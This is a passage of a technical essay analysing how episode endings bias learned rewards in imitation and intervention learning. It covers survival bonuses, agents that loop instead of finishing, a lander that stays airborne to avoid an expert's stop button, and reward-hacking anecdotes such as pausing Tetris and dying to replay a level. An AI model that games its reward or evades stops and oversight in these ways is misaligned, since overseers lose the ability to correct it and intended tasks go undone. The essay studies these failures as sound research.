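The aim is to match the expert's occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. Ho and Ermon derive the method for tasks that never end. If an episode ends after T steps, its total weight in this measure is (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), the same as the return from a constant reward of 1. The classifier classifies one step at a time, so it learns the relative frequency of each step but not this total. It therefore cannot directly detect that the agent's episodes are longer or shorter than the expert's.

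### Three formulas and their signs

The table shows three common rewards, using natural logarithms.

| Classifier's output D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (looks like the agent) | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 (undecided) | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 (looks like the expert) | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rise with D, so they all reward the agent for resembling the expert. But they treat the end of an episode differently, because the done flag sets the value of everything after it to zero.

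The first reward is never negative, so continuing can't reduce the agent's return. This gives the agent a survival bonus, as a curiosity reward does. The second is never positive, so it acts as a per-step penalty that the agent can escape by ending the episode. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that users therefore need to know something about the true reward before picking a formula that works.

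The third reward is the sum of the other two and can take either sign. It comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method designed to recover a reward that still works when the environment's dynamics change (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Early in training, the classifier easily distinguishes the unskilled agent from the expert, so this reward is mostly negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then often learn to finish the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

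The first two biases remain even when imitation succeeds. Fu and colleagues note that GAIL's classifier should then output 0.5 at every step, because it can no longer distinguish the agent from the expert. This makes the reward a constant +0.69 or −0.69 per step, depending on the formula, which would give even a perfect imitator a reason to lengthen or shorten its episodes. AIRL's formula gives a reward of 0 at that point.

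AIRL has a different problem with constants. It splits the quantity it learns into a reward g and a shaping term, γh(s′) − h(s). Under Fu and colleagues' assumptions, g equals the true reward plus an unknown constant. The demonstrations can't determine this constant, because adding k to g and k/(1 − γ) to h leaves the learned quantity unchanged. Someone who trains a new agent on g alone, in a task whose episodes vary in length, may therefore add a survival bonus or a step penalty without knowing it.

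### An untrained classifier on Hopper

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent could do with only a survival bonus. They fixed the classifier's output, D, at 0.5, so the reward −log(1 − D) was 0.69 at every step, whatever the agent did. On Hopper, without demonstrations or a learned reward, the agent still reached an episode reward of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioural cloning.

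Hopper's scoring suggests what this agent was doing. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) describes the task reward as a bonus for staying upright, plus a reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for large torques. In the standard version, the bonus is 1 per step and the time limit is 1,000 steps, so a robot that stands still until time runs out scores about 1,000.

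The agent had probably learned to balance with little or no forward movement. Kostrikov and colleagues don't describe how it moved, and a robot that hopped forward and fell sooner could have reached the same score. But in one of Pardo and colleagues' experiments, Hopper agents learned to stand still and collect the bonus, so the simpler explanation, that this agent mostly balanced, is plausible.

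An imitation method that scores 1,000 on Hopper may therefore have learned nothing from its expert. But GAIL doesn't always depend on the done flag. It matched the expert on Hopper in fixed-length tests by Gleave and colleagues, where falling didn't end the episode.

Voelcker and colleagues conclude that DIAYN, a method that learns without a task reward, also needs early endings to behave as intended. DIAYN trains an agent to perform behaviours that a classifier can tell apart. Its developers tested it on a version of Hopper where the episode ends when the robot falls, and the robot learned a variety of dynamic movements. Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version where a fall doesn't end the episode, and the robot moved straight into distinct static poses. The second robot also has an extra joint, so the missing end signal isn't the only difference between the two experiments.

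### Why the learner prefers to loop

A survival bonus helps on Hopper because the expert also stays upright. In a task that ends on success, the same bonus gives the agent a reason not to finish. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. From state 1, the agent can only move to state 2. From state 2, it can return to state 1 or move to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert reaches the goal in two steps, while an agent that loops back to state 1 once takes four.

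If a step makes up a share e of the expert's recorded steps and a share b of the agent's, the best possible classifier outputs D = e/(e + b).

| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of looping agent's steps | D | −log(1 − D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 → 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 → goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

With γ = 0.99, the two paths have these returns:

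direct: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 ≈ 1.78

looping: 0.693 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 ≈ 2.44

The agent does better by looping, although the classifier has correctly identified the backward step as one the expert never takes. (The paper prints the two non-zero rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base scales both returns equally and doesn't affect which is larger.)

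The direct path has the higher return only if the reward for 1 → 2 is less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, that limit is about 2% of the goal reward, but the reward for 1 → 2 is 63% of it. With these rewards, the agent would go straight to the goal only if γ were below about 0.73.

Further training is unlikely to correct this, even though the classifier adapts to the agent's behaviour. If the agent loops forever, half of its steps are 1 → 2, the same share as the expert's, so that step still earns 0.693. From state 2, endless looping has a discounted return of 0.99 × 0.693/(1 − 0.99²), or about 34.5. Because the agent never takes the step to the goal, the classifier assigns that step an increasing probability D of being the expert's, and its reward rises. But for the reward to exceed 34.5, D would have to be within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, and implementations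 usually cap the reward at a much lower value.

A perfect classifier doesn't remove the problem either. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) consider a classifier that gives a reward R for every expert action and 0 for every other action. An agent can follow the expert until the last step and then alternate between wrong and right actions forever. This earns a higher discounted return than finishing whenever γ > 1 − γ², which is true for γ above about 0.618. Because the classifier never gives a reward below 0, wrong actions only delay the agent's next reward.

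### A learned reward for the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues trace these biases to the convention of giving the absorbing state a reward of zero. Zero is the lowest reward under the first formula and the highest under the second. They correct the biases by using the classifier to set this reward as well.

They add one number to the description of each state, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 everywhere else. All the other numbers are 0 in the absorbing state. Whenever an episode really ends, they append a step in which the agent stays in the absorbing state, and they do the same with the expert's recordings. The classifier then judges these steps like any others. If it gives the absorbing state a reward r_abs, the final step of an episode is worth

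r + γ r_abs/(1 − γ)

instead of just r. This resembles the closing payment c/(1 − γ) that makes a constant reward indifferent to episode length, except that the agent's data and the expert's now determine its size. The researchers found that using the formula directly was much less stable than letting the learner estimate the absorbing state's value by bootstrapping.

In the three-state task, both the expert and the looping agent eventually reach the goal, so suppose the classifier outputs 0.5 for the absorbing state and the other rewards stay the same. Staying in that state returns 0.693/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 69.3. The direct path then returns 1.78 + 0.99² × 69.3 ≈ 69.7, and the loop returns 2.44 + 0.99⁴ × 69.3 ≈ 69.0. The agent now prefers the direct path because the loop's two extra steps earn less reward than two steps in the absorbing state.

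The main test of the correction used a simulated Kuka robot arm with three blocks on a table. One task was to reach a chosen block as quickly as possible, and the other was to push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied the demonstrations. The agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations, when it used the reward −log(1 − D) with no special treatment of the absorbing state. With the correction, it learned quickly from the same kind of noisy human data.

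### Endings that mean success and endings that mean failure

Kostrikov and colleagues' correction uses a single absorbing state for every kind of ending. The arm tasks could end in only one way, but Jena and colleagues argue that the correction stops working when an episode can end in either success or failure, because both outcomes lead to the same state.

They tested this in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. Two of the tasks, Empty and DoorKey, end only when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. The other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one always ends the episode. In DistShift, reaching the goal or entering the lava ends the episode.

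The table gives success rates over 60 test episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. The two constant rewards come from a classifier fixed at 0.5.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant +0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
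| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the positive reward, agents almost never finished the task, even in Empty, where they only had to walk to a green square, and their episodes ran to the time limit. With a constant penalty, agents solved Empty perfectly without any demonstrations, the reverse of the Hopper result. In GoToDoor, agents with the constant penalty went to the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. Their success rate is 25% in the paper's text but 38% in its table. In RedBlueDoors, where the quickest way to end the episode is through the blue door, agents with the constant penalty never succeeded.

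The agents with a learned absorbing-state reward opened the right door in 26% of GoToDoor episodes, about the rate expected from opening doors at random. This is partly because, at γ = 0.99 and 0.69 per step, entering the absorbing state is worth about 68.6 on the final step, whichever door the agent opened. The classifier can still give the wrong door a lower reward, but only for one step. If the agent's walk towards the red door doesn't yet resemble the expert's, each step earns less than a step in the absorbing state, so the agent has an incentive to end the episode by opening the nearest door.

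This comparison is weakened by Jena and colleagues' use of a different kind of learning algorithm from the original when they reimplemented the correction. Their version learned slowly even in DoorKey, where episodes can't end in failure. Some of its lower scores may therefore reflect slow or unstable learning, although that is a less natural explanation for its near-chance result in GoToDoor.

The correction also leaves the information in the done flag available to the learner. Suppose a classifier for Hopper received only the number that marks the absorbing state. If the expert never fell, this state would appear only in the agent's recordings, and the classifier would learn to give it a low reward. Under AIRL's formula, that reward would be strongly negative, so an agent trained on it would learn to stay upright and could score about 1,000 points without learning anything about hopping.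 The sign of the survival bonus would then come from the demonstrations rather than from a formula, which is an improvement for someone who wants a working robot. Measuring how well the method imitates movement would still require episodes of fixed length.

### Rewards of either sign

Jena and colleagues propose AIRL's formula, log D − log(1 − D), as a "neutral" reward for GAIL's classifier. In their idealized argument, an expert action earns R and any other action earns −R. If an agent alternates between wrong and right actions, its rewards cancel out. If it ends the episode early with a wrong action, it is penalized where the expert would have been rewarded. Following the expert therefore earns more than either.

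The argument assumes that every wrong step can lead to at most one right step before the next wrong one. If one wrong step set the agent back by ten steps, it could earn ten rewards for each penalty, and the agent would again benefit from looping. A trained classifier might reduce this effect by detecting that the agent takes those ten steps more often than the expert does.

The neutral reward had the highest success rate in all three MiniGrid tasks with several endings. In GoToDoor, it succeeded in 97% of episodes and log D in 93%, a difference of only about two episodes out of 60. The evidence that it outperforms the positive reward and the learned absorbing-state reward is stronger.

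The ranking reversed on simulated robots. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six robot tasks. The table shows results for the three formulas discussed here, with agents trained using PPO on five expert recordings. Scores are normalized so that successful imitation gives about 1.

| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
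| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Walker2d | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three rewards work on HalfCheetah and Reacher, the two tasks where every episode lasts the same number of steps. In the other four tasks, a fall or similar failure ends the episode, and only the positive reward works reliably. As the theory predicts, the choice of formula matters in the tasks where the agent can influence when the episode ends.

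Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than thought. The choice of tasks could also explain the results, because in five of the six an episode can't end early on success. A survival bonus is harmless on HalfCheetah and Reacher and useful on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, so the looping seen in MiniGrid can't show up on them. In the sixth task, BipedalWalker, an episode also ends when the robot reaches the far end of the course. The positive reward scored 0.97 there, which gives Wang's suggestion some support.

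The neutral reward probably fails on Hopper because, early in training, the classifier easily recognizes the agent, and falling is the quickest way to stop the resulting penalties. An unskilled agent can fall within a few steps on Hopper, but in most MiniGrid tasks it first has to find a door or the goal to end the episode. In Gleave and colleagues' fixed-length tests, where falling did not end the episode, AIRL matched the expert on Hopper.

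The learning algorithm also matters. On BipedalWalker, the neutral reward did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3, which reuses old experience. So a reward that can take either sign isn't automatically free of bias.

A positive reward isn't sufficient either. Wang also tried e^D, which ranges from 1 to about 2.7 and so gives even the least convincing step a reward of at least 1. It scored only 0.56 on Hopper, 0.24 on Walker2d and about 0 on Ant. D itself, which ranges from 0 to 1, scored at least 0.89 on every task. Wang attributes e^D's failures to the guaranteed reward for poor steps early in training. With a survival bonus that large, an agent has less to gain from resembling the expert.

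### Setting the offset deliberately

Some work from 2025 and 2026 keeps the done flag and chooses the sign of the learned reward to suit the task. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) uses AIRL to train simulated drivers on recordings of real traffic. A vehicle's episode ends if it crashes or leaves the road. AIRL's classifier usually identifies simulated drivers correctly, so the average reward is negative, and the drivers tend to crash to end their episodes as fast as possible.

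In earlier work, the team had added a constant of 5 to every reward. This made survival worthwhile, but the strength of the incentive depended on the classifier. If the average reward is −3, the constant raises it to 2, but a sharper classifier that gives −6 leaves it at −1, and crashing pays again. (These averages are invented.) The newer method recalculates the constant in each training round n:

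c(n) = target − average reward in round n

The average reward then stays at the target no matter how good the classifier is. The table compares the two versions using the team's earlier driver model. The position error is the distance between the simulated and real road users after ten seconds.

| Test data | Collisions, fixed constant | Collisions, adaptive | Position error, fixed constant | Position error, adaptive |
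| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScenario | 1.09% | 0.67% | 7.86 m | 7.79 m |
| INTERACTION | 1.38% | 0.70% | 8.51 m | 9.05 m |
| INTERACTION, after training on DeepScenario | 5.54% | 3.24% | 16.05 m | 14.44 m |

The collision figures are for vehicles, and those in the DeepScenario row include only crashes with other vehicles. Collisions fell by roughly 40% to 50%, while position error fell in two tests and rose in one. Each figure is an average over seven training runs, and results varied enough between runs that the two methods' ranges partly overlap.

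Because a crash shortens the episode here, adding a positive constant can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Konstantinidis and colleagues write that the constant encourages survival without changing which behaviour is best according to the classifier, which would be true if every episode had the same length. Their experiments with different targets suggest that the constant does change which behaviour earns the most. As the target rose, vehicles crashed less, and their position error first fell and then rose again, which the team interprets as a shift from realism towards robustness.

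The chosen targets were 9 for DeepScenario and 33 for INTERACTION. At the paper's discount factor of 0.95, an average reward of 33 adds up to about 609 over a full 50-step episode, while raising the classifier's output from 0.1 to 0.9 on one step adds only 4.4. The offset is therefore a strong, deliberate survival bonus, and it relies on the designers' knowledge that an early ending in this simulator means failure.

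Tasks that end on success need the opposite sign. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, refine a large pretrained robot policy called pi-0.5 on tasks such as threading and assembly. Their reward doesn't come from a classifier trained against the agent. It compares the probability that a cloned policy gives to an action with the probability under a uniform choice:

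r = α(log π(a|s) − log p(a|s))

Here π is the cloned policy, p is the uniform policy and α sets the scale. Actions that resemble the demonstrations earn a positive reward, so an agent could collect more by staying close to the demonstrated behaviour without completing the task. To prevent this, Scherer and colleagues subtract the highest reward found in the demonstrations and clip any remaining positive values to zero. The agent then accumulates penalties until it completes the task.

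In simulation, the median success rate rose from 14% to 92% in threading and from 78% to 98% in coffee making, but only from 22% to 27% in nut assembly. The paper doesn't report a run without the shift, so these results don't show how much it contributed. The shift is safe in these tasks because only success triggers the absorbing state. In GoToDoor, the same penalty would give the agent a reason to open the nearest door.

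*Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies the reverse problem in contrastive reinforcement learning, where the learner gives too little weight to failure. This method learns to reach goals by distinguishing future states that followed an action from unrelated ones. The comparison captures the relative likelihood of different futures but not how much of the future an early failure removes. At γ = 0.99, an episode that ends after 10 steps has 9.6% of the total discounted weight of one that never ends. The learner therefore overestimates its chances of reaching a goal by a dangerous route.

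The paper's method, Safe-CRL, restores the missing weight both when it learns to predict futures and when it updates the policy. Safe-CRL uses no additional information except the one-bit failure signal, and it improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation and walking tasks. It counts an episode with no observed failure as survived, even if a time limit cut the episode short. The paper leaves a fuller treatment of time limits to future work.

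## Robots whose episodes end when a human steps in

A person supervising a robot can end an episode by pressing a stop button. The done flag then reflects that person's judgement that the robot was doing something wrong. Designers usually want the robot to learn from this judgement, but the flag can have a stronger effect than they intended.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied an emergency stop that gives the robot no other instruction. Their main task is Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft fires its engines to land on a pad. An episode succeeds if its score reaches 200. The lander starts with a prior policy, π₀, which copies recordings of an expert. This policy encodes some knowledge of how to land but is far from optimal.

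The expert is a program, not a person. It was trained on the true score and can estimate how many points each action will eventually gain or lose. It stops the lander whenever an action is worse than its own choice by more than a threshold, set at 5, 3 or 1 points. A lower threshold makes the expert stricter, so its stops carry more information.

The learner never receives the score. It gets −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, which the researchers call a residual reward because it comes on top of the preferences already built into the prior policy. Their method, RIFT, maximizes the discounted sum of

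−e − ω KL(π‖π₀)

where e is 1 if the expert presses stop and 0 if not. The KL term measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the prior's, and is zero only when they are identical. The weight ω is small, 0.001 in this task.

The pull towards the prior matters because a policy can avoid stops without landing. In one experiment, the expert intervened only when the lander descended too fast near the ground. RIFT learned to land, while RLIF, an earlier method without this pull, learned to stay away from the ground. In another comparison, which used the threshold rule, RIFT succeeded in 99% of episodes and RLIF in 62%. When each stop came 32 steps late, RIFT's success rate was still 99%, while RLIF's was 1%.

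### Stops that carry no penalty

In a control experiment, Pronovost and colleagues set the residual reward to zero at every step but still recorded each stop as a termination. The policy should then have stayed close to its prior. Instead, the intervention rate fell, the policy moved away from the prior, and its success rate collapsed. They report these results in training curves and words, without final percentages.

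With the penalty gone, a stop affects the lander's return only by removing the reward it would have received afterwards. Two sources of reward remain, because −ω KL is the sum of a prior term and an entropy term. The prior term, ω log π₀, favours actions that are likely under the prior, and the entropy term favours varied actions. If together they average a positive amount k per step, they act as a survival bonus whenever a stop is recorded as a termination.

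In the exact objective, however, k is zero for a policy that matches the prior, because the two terms cancel, so the policy loses nothing when the episode stops. A policy that differs from the prior can even gain from a stop, because stopping ends the KL penalty. Pronovost and colleagues explain the collapse by noting that a policy can't collect its other rewards after the episode ends, but this explanation requires those rewards to be positive overall.

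The paper's implementation could have made them positive. It tunes the weight of the entropy term automatically, so the two terms don't have to cancel. It also replaces the prior with a narrow bell curve around the prior's preferred action. The probability density at the centre of this curve is greater than 1, so its logarithm is positive. The paper doesn't test whether either detail caused the collapse.

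*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) shows that such leftovers can matter when episodes may end early. In one example, dropping a constant changes which policy is best, even though that constant is harmless in ordinary soft actor-critic, the family of algorithms RIFT builds on.

A very small leftover could be enough to favor avoiding stops. Suppose k is 0.004, an invented figure, so that an endless future is worth 0.4 at γ = 0.99. With the researchers' settings, moving one engine control by 0.1 from the prior's preferred value reduces the reward by 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002 per step, or by a discounted total of 0.2 if it continues forever. A lander that makes this change and avoids every stop therefore has a return of 0.2, while one that follows the prior and triggers a stop immediately gets almost nothing.

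A collapse in success alone would be weaker evidence, because zero-reward training can also fail for another reason. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, performance collapsed when the researchers used the prior's original probabilities, and the bell-curve approximation fixed this. They used that approximation in all their main experiments, and the intervention rate also fell in the lander control. Both facts point to the stops as the cause.

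### Recording the stop as a truncation

Recording the stop as a truncation, as for a time limit, fixes this by changing the learning target from −e to −e + γV(s′). The table continues the example, assuming V(s′) = 0.4.

| Added reward for a stop | Total cost of a stop recorded as a termination | Total cost of a stop recorded as a truncation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.396 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.396 | 1 |

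Truncation therefore removes the incentive that comes from the learning target, provided the estimate V(s′) is accurate. The lander never acts in the state that follows a stop, so this estimate can be poor. If the expert intervenes whenever the lander enters a certain region, no recorded step starts there, and the learner has to extrapolate from states outside it. Errors in the estimate could make a stop look better or worse than it is.

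Truncation can also make the intended penalty larger. If a stop is a termination, the worst return from the −1 penalty is −1, because the episode is over. With truncation, the value of the next state includes the expected penalties for later stops, so a policy that would trigger a stop at every step has a value of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. This is consistent with the objective, which penalizes every unacceptable action.

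The reset still limits what the lander can experience, however the software records the stop. When the simulated expert had a 99% chance of missing a justified stop at each step, RIFT succeeded in 95% of episodes. When the expert added enough false stops to interrupt 99% of episodes of normal length, success fell to 61%. Pronovost and colleagues attribute this difference to false stops preventing the lander from reaching later states. False stops also add undeserved penalties, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lost experience.

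The paper doesn't report a zero-reward run on Lunar Lander that differs from the control only in using truncation. The researchers did use zero-reward runs to choose a training schedule that kept performance stable, which indirectly supports the remedy. A direct comparison could also start some episodes in the states that normally follow a stop. If the lander still avoided stops with truncation alone, but not after these starting states were added, the likely cause would be poor estimates of unseen states.

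Milosevic and colleagues describe another option, which they call virtual termination. After a violation, the agent gets no credit for later rewards, but the KL penalty continues as if the episode were still running. In their alternative, an absorbing state, both the rewards and the penalty end. For the lander with zero residual reward, a stop under virtual termination would neither take away reward nor relieve the agent of a penalty, because the only remaining term, the KL penalty, would continue.

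### What a passenger dislikes

Other researchers end episodes early on purpose to provide information. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) consider a self-driving car whose passenger may end the ride early. The car receives an ordinary reward for driving but isn't told what makes the passenger uncomfortable.

In their model, each action in each state has a hidden cost, c, and the passenger's discomfort accumulates. The probability that the passenger ends the ride at a given step is

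P(stop) = 1/(1 + e^(−(C − b)))

where C is the sum of the costs so far and b sets the passenger's tolerance. Suppose that b = 6 and that each annoyance costs 1. The passenger then ends the ride with a probability of 0.25% per step after no annoyances, 4.7% after three and 50% after six. The last action before the stop may therefore deserve little of the blame, although an ordinary learner sees only that the ride ended after it.

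The method, TermPG, trains three neural networks to estimate the hidden costs from recent stretches of driving. Stretches that end in a stop are positive examples and the rest are negative, so the car also learns from steps when the passenger didn't object. For each step, TermPG uses the lowest of the three cost estimates, which encourages the car to try actions whose costs are uncertain. The car's observation includes the running total of these estimates. TermPG also replaces the fixed discount factor with the predicted probability that the ride will continue, so future rewards count for less when a stop is likely.

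The researchers built a game called Backseat Driver, in which a car on an endless five-lane road earns rewards for overtaking. In one experiment, an imaginary passenger disliked coins on the road and ended rides early because of them. The car could see the coins, but it could learn to avoid them only from the early endings. In another experiment, five people marked when they would end a ride because of "continual discomfort". The researchers trained a model on these 512 examples and used it as the passenger.

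They also tested MinAtar Breakout, where the hidden costs penalized habits such as keeping the paddle at the side of the screen. The table gives the average reward over five training runs, with standard deviations.

| Agent | Coins | Model of human stops | MinAtar Breakout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient | 5.3 ± 0.8 | 4.9 ± 1.5 | 1.4 ± 2.8 |
| Policy gradient with a fixed penalty per stop | 5.9 ± 1.4 | 7.4 ± 1.7 | 0.5 ± 0.03 |
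| TermPG | 8.7 ± 1.4 | 8.3 ± 1.3 | 8.2 ± 0.3 |
| TermPG with a penalty for predicted costs | 6.0 ± 0.8 | 11.8 ± 1.5 | 2.3 ± 2.3 |
| TermPG with a fixed discount factor | 6.9 ± 0.6 | 5.9 ± 0.7 | 0.5 ± 0.02 |

In the coin experiment, TermPG earned 47% more than the best ordinary agent, although the paper's text describes this as double. In the task with the model of human stops, TermPG's advantage over a fixed penalty was smaller than one standard deviation unless it also penalized predicted costs. That penalty lowered the reward in the other two tasks. The fixed discount factor did worse in all three, so predicting when the ride would end helped beyond giving the car its running total.

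These scores measure the reward the car collected, not the passenger's comfort. Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and collecting reward are compatible goals, because a longer ride gives the car more time to collect reward. This holds in their model, where rewards are never negative. If each step of driving gave a reward of −1, an early stop would raise the car's total reward, and the car could use what it had learned about the passenger to provoke one.

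### How much of the future survives

Safe-CRL, the goal-reaching method from *Arrive and Survive*, learns from a failure signal supplied by the simulator instead of a person. The signal is a single bit that marks a fall or contact with a hazard, and Safe-CRL uses it to keep the learner from overrating dangerous routes.

Safe-CRL trains a small network to estimate the survival mass, Z, which is the share of the discounted future that comes before a failure. For each training label, the method draws a random number of steps and checks whether the robot failed within that time. Larger numbers are less likely, at a rate set by the discount factor. When the learner compares actions, it adds log Z to each action's goal-reaching score.

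If a robot has L valid steps left before it fails, the survival mass is

Z = 1 − γ^L

This is the return from a survival bonus of +1 per step, multiplied by 1 − γ. Safe-CRL therefore estimates the same quantity that a survival-only agent maximizes, but uses it to weight progress towards a goal. Suppose two actions look equally good for reaching the goal, but one leads to failure after 10 steps and the other after 500. At γ = 0.99, log Z is −2.35 for the first and −0.01 for the second, so the learner prefers the safer action.

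The researchers compared Safe-CRL with Scaling-CRL, the method it extends, on 12 simulated navigation and walking tasks. In all 12, agents trained with Safe-CRL spent more time at the goal and survived longer on average. The table shows results for three of the tasks, averaged over five training runs, with episodes of at most 1,000 steps.

| Task | Method | Steps at the goal | Steps survived | Episodes that reached the goal |
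| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant Goal | Scaling-CRL | 277 | 422 | 87% |
| Ant Goal | Safe-CRL | 684 | 911 | 81% |
| Ant Big Maze | Scaling-CRL | 122 | 300 | 62% |
| Ant Big Maze | Safe-CRL | 371 | 768 | 52% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | Scaling-CRL | 8 | 112 | 31% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | Safe-CRL | 474 | 647 | 67% |

Safe-CRL reached the goal less often in five of the 12 tasks, including both Ant tasks in the table. Its robots stayed at the goal longer when they got there, but the extra safety apparently made some attempts fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

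Most of the improvement came from the log Z term. In a smaller test on Humanoid Goal, adding log Z alone raised the time at the goal from 14 steps to 289. Correcting only how the learner weights its training examples raised it to 28, and both changes together raised it to 297. Scaling up log Z generally lengthened survival but had mixed effects on reaching goals, much like increasing a survival bonus.

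### Leak or feedback

The same early ending can be legitimate feedback or a leak, depending on whether the designer means the agent to learn from it or from something else. In the zero-reward control, Pronovost and colleagues switched off the −1 penalty, which they had chosen to convey the expert's judgement. The termination still conveyed that judgement, though they had not intended it to, and the strength of this signal depended on unrelated details of the software.

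TermPG is designed to learn from a passenger's early stop, so that signal isn't a leak. It would be a leak if researchers used the same rides to test whether a car could learn comfort from written ratings alone. The car might then drive more smoothly because bad rides ended early, even if it had learned nothing from the ratings.

A practical check for this is to set the intended signal to zero, as in the lander experiment. If the agent still learns to avoid the endings, it is getting some of its information from elsewhere. The check is less useful for Safe-CRL, because the ending is the signal under study, and without it the method would have no information about failure.

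A legitimate signal can still describe the task poorly. RLIF used the expert's stops as its designers intended, but its lander avoided them by staying in the air.

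## Agents that pause, quit early or go in circles

Researchers have described many agents that behave like the lander that stayed in the air to avoid the stop button. They pause a losing game, die on purpose or drive in circles, and in each case the behaviour follows from how the episode ends or how reward builds up. Most of these accounts are anecdotes without a control run, so they are better evidence that an incentive existed than of how often agents find one.

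### Pausing a lost game

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings and Time Travel* (2013) describes a program by Tom Murphy VII that plays Nintendo games. The program uses a recording of a person playing to find numbers in the console's memory that tend to go up, as a score does. It then chooses button presses by search rather than with a learned policy, trying out possible futures to find presses that raise those numbers and rewinding the game after each attempt.

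In Tetris, the player stacks falling pieces, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. Murphy's program stacked them badly. Just before the last piece would have ended the game, the program paused it and never resumed.

The numbers don't change while the game is paused, so pausing is worth 0. Losing presumably lowered some of them, so it was worth less than 0. The idle submarine in Seaquest collected a survival bonus at every step, but pausing was better than losing for this program even without a bonus, because it could put off the loss forever.

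If an unfinished game counted as a loss when a time limit expired, an agent that discounts future rewards would still have some incentive to pause. At γ = 0.99, delaying a 10-point penalty for losing by 100 steps reduces it to 3.7 points. A penalty of c for each paused step would remove the incentive if c/(1 − γ), the total discounted penalty for pausing forever, were greater than the penalty for losing. Here, c would have to be more than 0.1. Removing the pause button from the available actions is simpler.

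### Dying to replay level 1

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and scores by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that earlier researchers had reported. The agent gets itself killed at a precise moment on level 1, which makes it repeat part of the level. Level 2 takes a long time to master, so the agent scores more by replaying level 1.

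Suppose the agent earns 1 point per step on level 1 but only 0.2 on level 2, which it plays badly. Dying interrupts play for 10 steps and then gives the agent another 100 steps of level 1. With γ = 0.99, the agent faces this choice at the end of level 1:

| Choice | Value if play continues after a death | Value if a lost life ends the episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go on to level 2 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
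| Die and replay level 1 once | 64.0 | 0 |

Ending the training episode at each lost life would therefore remove the incentive. Saunders and colleagues list that setting for their Space Invaders agent but not for Road Runner, so the Road Runner agent probably received credit for points it scored after dying. Roderick and colleagues doubted that losing a life could be the best policy. The Road Runner exploit isn't quite a counterexample, because Saunders and colleagues call it a local optimum, and an agent that mastered level 2 would do better.

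Their own remedy was to block the deaths, because they wanted to know whether human oversight could prevent all of them on level 1. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched the game and replaced dangerous moves with safe ones. A neural network trained on those decisions then took over. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked move.

An early version of this network stopped the usual exploit, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote, apparently because the network didn't recognize that position as dangerous. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the network, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.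 Blocking made the exploit harder to carry out, but replaying level 1 was still rewarded, so the agent could still benefit from any gap in the network's coverage.

### A bicycle that circled

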